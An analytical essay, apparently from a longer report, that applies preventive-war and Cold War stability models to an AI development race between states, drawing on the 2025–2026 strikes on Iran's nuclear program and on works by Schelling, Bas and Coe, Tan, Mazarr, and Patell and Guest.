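Israel's main argument for attacking Iran in 2012 was that Israeli bombs would soon be unable to stop Iran's nuclear program, even if a weapon was still years away. Defense Minister Ehud Barak warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity" by moving enough of its uranium enrichment equipment to Fordow, a plant deep under a mountain. The United States had heavier bombs and therefore a longer window to respond, and it urged Israel to wait.

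Bas and Coe report that from 2003 to early 2005, the United States and Israel apparently thought Iran was within four years of building a nuclear weapon. In 2005 the United States moved its estimated date back to 2010 or later.

Israel did not attack in 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that such deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success. A late deal is easier to enforce, because cheating would lead to immediate conflict rather than just sanctions, but it must be more generous. A state that expects a generous late deal has reason to refuse an early one and keep building.

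The United States left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, but building a working weapon would have taken longer. Governments disagreed about whether Iran was trying to build one. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that it was not, while Israel said it had evidence of secret work on a weapon. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had repeatedly denied that Iran was building a bomb, according to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026).

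Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, using its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses the previous October and weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. President Trump's 60-day deadline for a new nuclear agreement had also just passed. Iran's temporary weakness and the end of the deadline explain the date of the attack better than any known step toward a bomb.

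Iran's greater openness at the last moment did not prevent the bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began before they could.

The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but outsiders knew less afterward about what remained. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran may still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make up to ten bombs after further processing.

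The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, killing Khamenei, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Nuclear uncertainty was at most one reason. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, lists aims ranging from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring it could never have a nuclear weapon. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but by July they were fighting again. The immediate cause was Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). CFR's *Conflict With Iran*, updated in September, lists the nuclear program among the unresolved disputes.

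Suspicion has since shifted to places inspectors can't see. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent.

In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

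The bombing probably delayed an Iranian weapon, but it also made it harder to predict when Iran could have one. A cautious government is now more like the less certain observer, which acts at once. Iran hides its program partly because it fears another attack, and this secrecy gives its enemies a reason to strike.

### What outsiders can see of a rival's AI

Iran's enemies at least knew what material to look for and roughly how much of it a bomb required. AI has no equivalent of 90 percent enriched uranium, and the most visible signs of progress are indirect:

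| What outsiders can watch | What they can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and exports | Roughly how much computing power a country could have | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and what the chips are doing |
| Data centers and power supplies | The size and location of large sites and when they will open | Whether a site is training a model, running research or serving customers |
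| Staff | Hiring, departures, and whether researchers have stopped publishing | How much of the research AI now does |
| Papers and released models | The least that a rival's AI can do | Unreleased models and private methods |

A rival's chips and electricity limit how much it could be doing, and its published work shows the minimum it has already achieved. Its actual progress may lie anywhere in between. During a takeoff, even a delay like the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could hide a lot of progress. In Gan's 18-month example, a laboratory that hid its progress for two months, starting at month 15, would go from about 49 to 75 percent of the way through before outsiders learned of it.

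Access to the laboratory would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. METR's plausible range for the speedup at Anthropic still ran from 1.3 to 3 times. If the work remaining before a threshold would have taken two years at the old pace, it would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace and eight months at 3 times. A rival's intelligence service, with less access than METR, would have to plan for an even wider range.

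Governments have no shared definition of the threshold, and having one would not settle whether a rival had crossed it. The AI Futures Project's test for an Automated Coder depends on a choice between engineers and AI that no company has to make, so even a company's own managers would have to guess whether their AI passed. Two governments with the same intelligence could disagree about whether a rival had crossed this threshold months ago or was still a year away.

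In both nuclear models, the target knows what it has done. An AI developer may not, because it can discover a model's abilities long after training. Anthropic and Cotra, for example, disagreed about whether the company had already crossed its own threshold for accelerated research. Even a spy who copied every internal assessment could therefore be misled by mistakes in them, and a government could honestly but wrongly deny having dangerous AI.

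A developer's ignorance also limits what inspection can achieve. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, the chance of detection must be at least 75 percent to prevent a buildup. If the developer had only a 60 percent chance of recognizing the threshold in time, inspectors who relied on its tests could not reach 75 percent, however much access they had.

Inspectors might do better to watch for decisions, such as starting a very large training run or giving AI systems control of most research computing. These steps require human approval and leave records, but they may come well before or well after AI systems reach the level of capability that a rival fears.

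AI may also be harder to deter than a weapons program because it earns money. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a target that is caught loses only what it spent on the buildup. If commercial sales cover most of that spending and *k* falls from 10 to 2, the chance of detection needed to prevent a buildup rises from 75 to 95 percent. But the model leaves out the other damage a strike would do. A country that depends on its data centers for ordinary business would have much more to lose than its investment, which should make it easier to deter.

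### Whether transparency calms a rival

In both theories, better information prevents mistaken strikes, but they differ on whether it prevents war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that is sure to be caught doesn't build. Bas and Coe find that without an agreement the target always keeps building, so better monitoring often just reveals that the target has reached the stage at which its rival will attack.

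The earlier two-stage example can show the size of this effect. The program again has a 20 percent chance each year of completing its current stage, and the observer attacks after five years without a report. Calculating the outcomes for different levels of monitoring gives:

| Yearly chance of a reliable report | Chance of war | Chance of a mistaken war | Chance the target gets the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
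| 0% | 66% | 33% | 34% |
| 20% | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 69% | 3% | 31% |
| 80% | 76% | Less than 1% | 24% |

Good monitoring almost eliminates mistaken wars, but it makes war as a whole more likely. A little monitoring makes war less likely overall, because reassuring reports give the target more time to finish. These figures assume that how long the observer is willing to wait stays fixed. In the full model, better monitoring usually makes the observer willing to wait longer, but Bas and Coe find that war still generally becomes more likely.

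A race for AI without an agreement resembles Bas and Coe's model, because countries would keep developing AI for commercial reasons even if their rivals could see their progress. The acceleration in OpenAI's published pretraining data, for example, would have given a worried foreign government more reason to hurry. If two countries had agreed to stop at some level and could verify it, their situation would be closer to Debs and Monteiro's model, and each improvement in monitoring would bring them closer to the point where cheating is no longer worthwhile.

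The effect of disclosure also depends on how much risk the recipient tolerates. Suppose the less certain observer narrowed its range from months 0–48 to months 18–30 after seeing a rival's published data. If it tolerated only a 2 percent monthly risk, it would put off action by 18 months. If it tolerated 5 percent, it would act about ten months sooner than it would have without the data. If the data instead showed that the threshold was only six months away, neither government would have reason to relax.

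Openness can be risky for a country. Iraq feared that inspectors would help its enemies find targets, and Iran refuses to discuss inspections while it is under threat. The largest AI data centers are already visible from space, so their owners have less to lose by revealing where they are. The greater risk for them is that inspectors could learn their methods or copy their models, either of which could help a follower catch up. The state with the most advanced AI therefore has the strongest commercial reason for secrecy, even though its secrets are the most alarming to others.

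Some information would reassure a rival without giving away methods. A developer might let inspectors confirm how many of its chips were serving ordinary customers, which would show how much computing power was left for research. This would reassure the rival only if it would learn quickly when the developer moved those chips to research.

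## Crisis stability and arms race stability during takeoff

A government that knows exactly how far its rival has progressed may still want to strike if it would lose much more by letting the rival strike first. Cold War strategists looked for ways to remove such incentives, and they came to distinguish crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, from arms race stability, in which neither side gains by a rapid build-up or fears that the other will gain by one.

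### When striking first pays

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. These invented payoffs show how it might happen. Each cell gives the result for A and then for B:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −90, −10 |
| A strikes | −10, −90 | −50, −50 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A does best to wait too. If A instead thinks B will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth −90*p* to A and striking is worth −10(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, so striking is better once *p* exceeds 20 percent.

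Suppose both sides then move their missiles onto submarines, so that the victim of an attack can always retaliate. Each side now loses 60 if it strikes first, 80 if it is struck first, and 70 if both strike at once. A does better by striking only if it thinks B is at least 86 percent likely to strike. Forces that can survive an attack also give leaders time to check a warning. Schelling's 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* describes them as forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

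Schelling was interested in how fear might multiply. Suppose each side starts with a 5 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear that the other will attack adds 0.8 points to its own chance of attacking. Each side's chance rises to 9 percent, then to 12.2, and eventually settles at 25. In the first example, a 25 percent chance of being attacked is enough to make a government attack even if it had no other reason to.

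The preventive motive can start this process. If a follower is thinking about sabotaging the leader's AI, the leader has reason to disable the follower's cyber forces first, which gives the follower reason to act sooner.

### How the two kinds of stability can conflict

Arms race stability concerns the years before a crisis. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as cooperation between enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence and reduce the burden of preparing for it. This cooperation didn't require either side to give up its own defense. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling called schemes against surprise attack "manifestly compatible with a national military policy".

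A measure that slows an arms race can make a crisis more dangerous. Schelling, in the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, discusses a limit on missiles. Suppose that a country can deter an attack only if it expects more than 100 of its missiles to survive, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker then needs this many missiles to leave only 100:

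| Missiles on each side | Missiles the attacker needs | Can either side disarm the other? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | Yes |
| 400 | 800 | No |
| 800 | 2,400 | No |

If a treaty limits each side to 200 missiles, neither can outbuild the other, but either could disarm the other by firing all of them. With 400 each, a first strike would fail, so both sides would be safer in a crisis. But they would have to build twice as many missiles, and might not stop there.

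### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

For AI, crisis stability would mean that neither state gains by attacking the other's AI projects first. Arms race stability would mean that neither gains by speeding up its own. Hardening data centers could improve crisis stability without slowing the race. A limit on chips could slow the race but leave each country with fewer, more vulnerable sites.

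Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes. AI research has no comparably distinct event, so leaders who suspect that a rival is close to a decisive advantage have to investigate, and takeoff speed determines whether they have time to. A week of investigation takes up about 2 percent of a one-year response window and a quarter of a four-week one.

A leader can also benefit from its AI without attacking anyone. It might steal secrets, win over the follower's allies or demand better terms in every dispute. The follower might lose the ability to refuse the leader's demands before either side saw any advantage in striking first.

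Retaliation for sabotage also works differently from nuclear retaliation, which deters because it would leave the attacker worse off than if it had never attacked. Suppose sabotage sets a leader back nine months, so that it goes from six months ahead to three months behind. The leader could set its rival back nine months too, but this would not repair its own data centers, and it would regain the lead only if it acted before the rival finished the takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the rival might finish before the leader had identified the saboteur.

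Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction gets the Cold War analogy backward, because it makes the threat of a first strike permanent. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance scholar David Tan first released in December 2025, uses a model to compare a nuclear standoff with a race to deploy AGI. Economists use "preemption" to mean moving before a competitor, even if nobody attacks anyone, so the model is mainly about arms race stability.

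Two states can deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value to the state that deploys first, *I* the investment needed, π the chance that the AI is safe, and *D* the loss that each state suffers if it isn't. In the simplest case the second state gets none of the benefit. Deploying is then worth

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π. Without a rival, a state would deploy only if *V* were greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π.

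For a nuclear first strike, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. A state that holds back is assumed to survive, so the expected loss does not cancel out. The formula for when a strike is worthwhile is the same as for deploying AGI without a rival. With an investment of 10 and an 80 percent chance of success, this gives:

| Loss from a catastrophe | Value needed to deploy AGI in a race | Value needed to deploy without a rival, or to launch a nuclear first strike |
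|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

The severity of an AI catastrophe has no effect on the race, whereas a more destructive nuclear war makes a first strike less attractive. If the loss is 100, what Tan calls the suicide region covers values between 12.5 and 37.5. At a value of 20, a state expects to lose 14 if it deploys and 20 if its rival deploys instead.

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow the race, because learning that *D* is larger does not change the decision. It could even speed up the race if each state believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. For example, if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, a state that thinks its AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent would deploy AI that was worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from deploying first.

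### Whether waiting really changes nothing

The expected loss cancels out only under the model's assumption that if one state waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the model's own formula for the chance of safe AI, 1 − e^(−λτ), which rises with research time τ at a rate set by λ.

The assumption can be relaxed in a formula that is not in the paper. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys at once if the first state waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Deploying is then better only if

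*V* > [*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*]/π

| Chance that the rival deploys at once | Value needed if the loss is 100 | Value needed if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

If the loss is 1,000, even a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back triples the value needed. The size of the catastrophe matters again once a state thinks there is any chance its rival would also hold back.

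The suicide region describes a near tie better than a race with a clear leader, because a longer lead raises the value needed for the leader to deploy immediately. Suppose that 12 months of safety research give an 80 percent chance of safe AI, and that the leader could deploy now but its rival needs six more months. If the leader waits, the rival's AI will have had 18 months of research and be 91 percent likely to be safe. With a loss of 100, that value rises from 12.5 to about 26. If the rival is two weeks behind, it rises only to about 14.

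Tan recognizes part of this. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from deploying, the leader can take time to work on safety. But if monitoring shows a follower that the leader is about to deploy, the follower may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more hopeful about the effects of shared danger. In the simplest version of this RAND model, the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse. But when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI can become worthwhile.

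Tan favors making any state or company that deploys uncertified AI forfeit a large deposit, and sharing the benefits of AGI. With a loss of 100, guaranteeing the second state 40 percent of the benefits raises the value needed to deploy in a race from 12.5 to 62.5, the level a planner would choose after counting both states' losses. But the state making this guarantee is about to become much stronger, and Fearon explains why a rival might not believe such a promise.

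### Riding out the transition

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on AI development. A state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that the rival has less reason to attack. The threat of retaliation is the hardest to rely on, because it may be unclear who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage.

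Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies mainly on making attacks fail. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is for the country to avoid disaster however the race turns out and to keep its options open afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it.

This should help crisis stability. In the earlier example of a wide lead, the follower lost 60 by launching a large attack but cut its chance of being dominated from 95 to 20 percent, for a net gain of 15. If dispersing and hardening data centers kept the same attack from cutting that chance below 40 percent, the follower would have a net loss of 5.

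The strategy does less for arms race stability. A country that can protect its data centers has less to fear from going faster, and its rival may want countermeasures of its own. Hardening could also slow AI development by diverting money and engineers. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should still be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

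The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that AI might improve too fast for anyone to withstand it. An anonymous blog's *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) argues that self-improving AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not static, so resilience might only postpone defeat. This objection applies especially to countermeasures, since the leader could have a new weapon ready before its rival had countered the last one.

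In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon, like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, doubts that AGI would make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. He concludes that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a nuclear power can survive a fast takeoff without matching every new weapon, though it may still have to make painful concessions. His argument doesn't apply to a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

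### Restraint combined with resilience

Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make society more resilient. He considers resilience the most important element. It includes protecting power grids and other infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing to operate during disruptions. The United States would also keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to strike without being punished.

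The promise not to attack addresses the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. In the opening example, a credible pledge that cut each side's initial chance of attacking from 5 to 3 percent would lower the final chance from 25 to 15 percent, below the level at which a government would attack out of fear alone. Better intelligence would also help by exposing false alarms.

The proposal could steady the arms race or accelerate it. Two countries that each try only to keep up could settle into a steady pace. But if each overestimates the other's progress, both will keep accelerating to close gaps that don't exist.

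The weak point of Mazarr's proposal is his expectation that progress will be gradual and uneven. He concedes that governments might behave differently if "a single, profound threshold" forced them to face strategic defeat. A pledge would be least reliable at that point, because governments would seem to have the most to gain by breaking it. Parity would also be hard to maintain in a fast takeoff, when even a two-month lag can become a large gap in capability.

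Mazarr replies that the strategy has "shock absorbers" for moments that feel like a brink, because hardened infrastructure and the ability to retaliate would remain if the pledge failed. This answers the fear of a sudden attack well, but it does less to reassure a follower that fears the leader will become too strong to resist, since protecting the leader's data centers removes one of the follower's few ways to prevent that.

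### Restraint by the leader

Patell and Guest address that fear by asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. A follower that expected to remain safe in second place would have less reason to attack or race. In Tan's model, this assurance would work like guaranteeing the follower a share of the benefits.

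Promises alone are unlikely to reassure rivals, and Patell and Guest show that making a sacrifice up front doesn't help much either. A leader that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack, so it would make the same sacrifice and then break its word. A promise is more credible if the leader faces a penalty only for breaking it. In their model, the penalty must be at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination. If AI makes the leader vastly richer, a penalty that looks enormous today could become trivial.

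One of their more speculative ideas is for the leader to place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States turned on its rivals. But if quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, losing half its chips would slow the country's research by just 29 percent.

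They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI should behave. Weapons could have built-in limits, so that a missile, for example, disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But a rival would find it difficult to verify that no unrestricted AI or weapons existed elsewhere, or that a restricted AI had not helped to build an unrestricted successor.

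Hendrycks and Khoja state the basic objection that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Intentions can also change. In Patell and Guest's model, a follower that believes the leader is peaceful today will still act if the chance that the leader later turns aggressive is greater than the follower's loss from acting divided by its loss from domination. If sabotage is certain to work, and the follower would lose 15 from sabotaging the leader and 100 from being dominated, it will act when that chance is above 15 percent.

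Patell and Guest reply that a rival doesn't have to be certain of its safety to hold off on sabotage. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The overall risk of destruction is 20 percent, enough to justify the sabotage. If signs of restraint lower the last probability to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 12 percent and the rival is better off waiting. Restraint may also only need to last until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

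This reply is most convincing in a slow takeoff, when diplomats have years to show that American intentions are steady and when the United States still depends on its reputation. In a fast takeoff, the rival would have to judge a government about to gain power that no government has ever had.

### When the response window is weeks

All three proposals contain measures that take longer than a few weeks to put in place:

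| Measure | Effect if it is ready before the takeoff | Prospects if work starts with weeks left |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed, hardened data centers | Attacks achieve less | Too late, since data centers take more than a year to build |
| Survivable nuclear forces | The leader risks disaster if it threatens the follower's survival | Launchers can move or hide, but new forces take years |
| Countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons | Some protection against foreseeable weapons | Perhaps possible in software, too late for most hardware |
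| Intelligence on foreign AI | Fewer false alarms | Too late to build new sources |
| Pledges of restraint | Some reassurance, if breaking them would be costly | Quick to make but hard to believe |
| Chips held abroad | The leader loses research speed if it breaks its promise | Probably too late to move enough chips |

Rideout holds up best against sudden attacks, because hardened sites and survivable forces protect a country even if its leaders have not agreed on what is happening. Rideout's plan to counter new weapons as they appear is much less likely to keep pace. The protective measures in Mazarr's proposal remain useful, but much of its diplomacy and its hope of parity are lost. Demonstrated restraint is weakened most, unless the leader has already limited what it can do.

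Political checks can also be too slow. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, partly to reassure other countries. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts hostilities without authorization must notify Congress within 48 hours and end them within 60 days. On Gan's 18-month path, the last quarter of the takeoff takes about one month, so a president could begin an attack and finish the takeoff before the 60-day deadline. A 2014 reform bill would have required consultation only for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week, and an AI-run cyberattack might meet neither condition.

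A leader could still reassure a nuclear-armed follower by not building a missile defense able to stop a large attack, because the follower would be able to see one being built. If the leader has no such defense when a fast takeoff begins, it probably can't build one in a few weeks, whatever its intentions. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. Similar restraint would reassure a rival about missile defense, but not about a cyberattack on the networks that control its weapons, because the leader could prepare that in secret.
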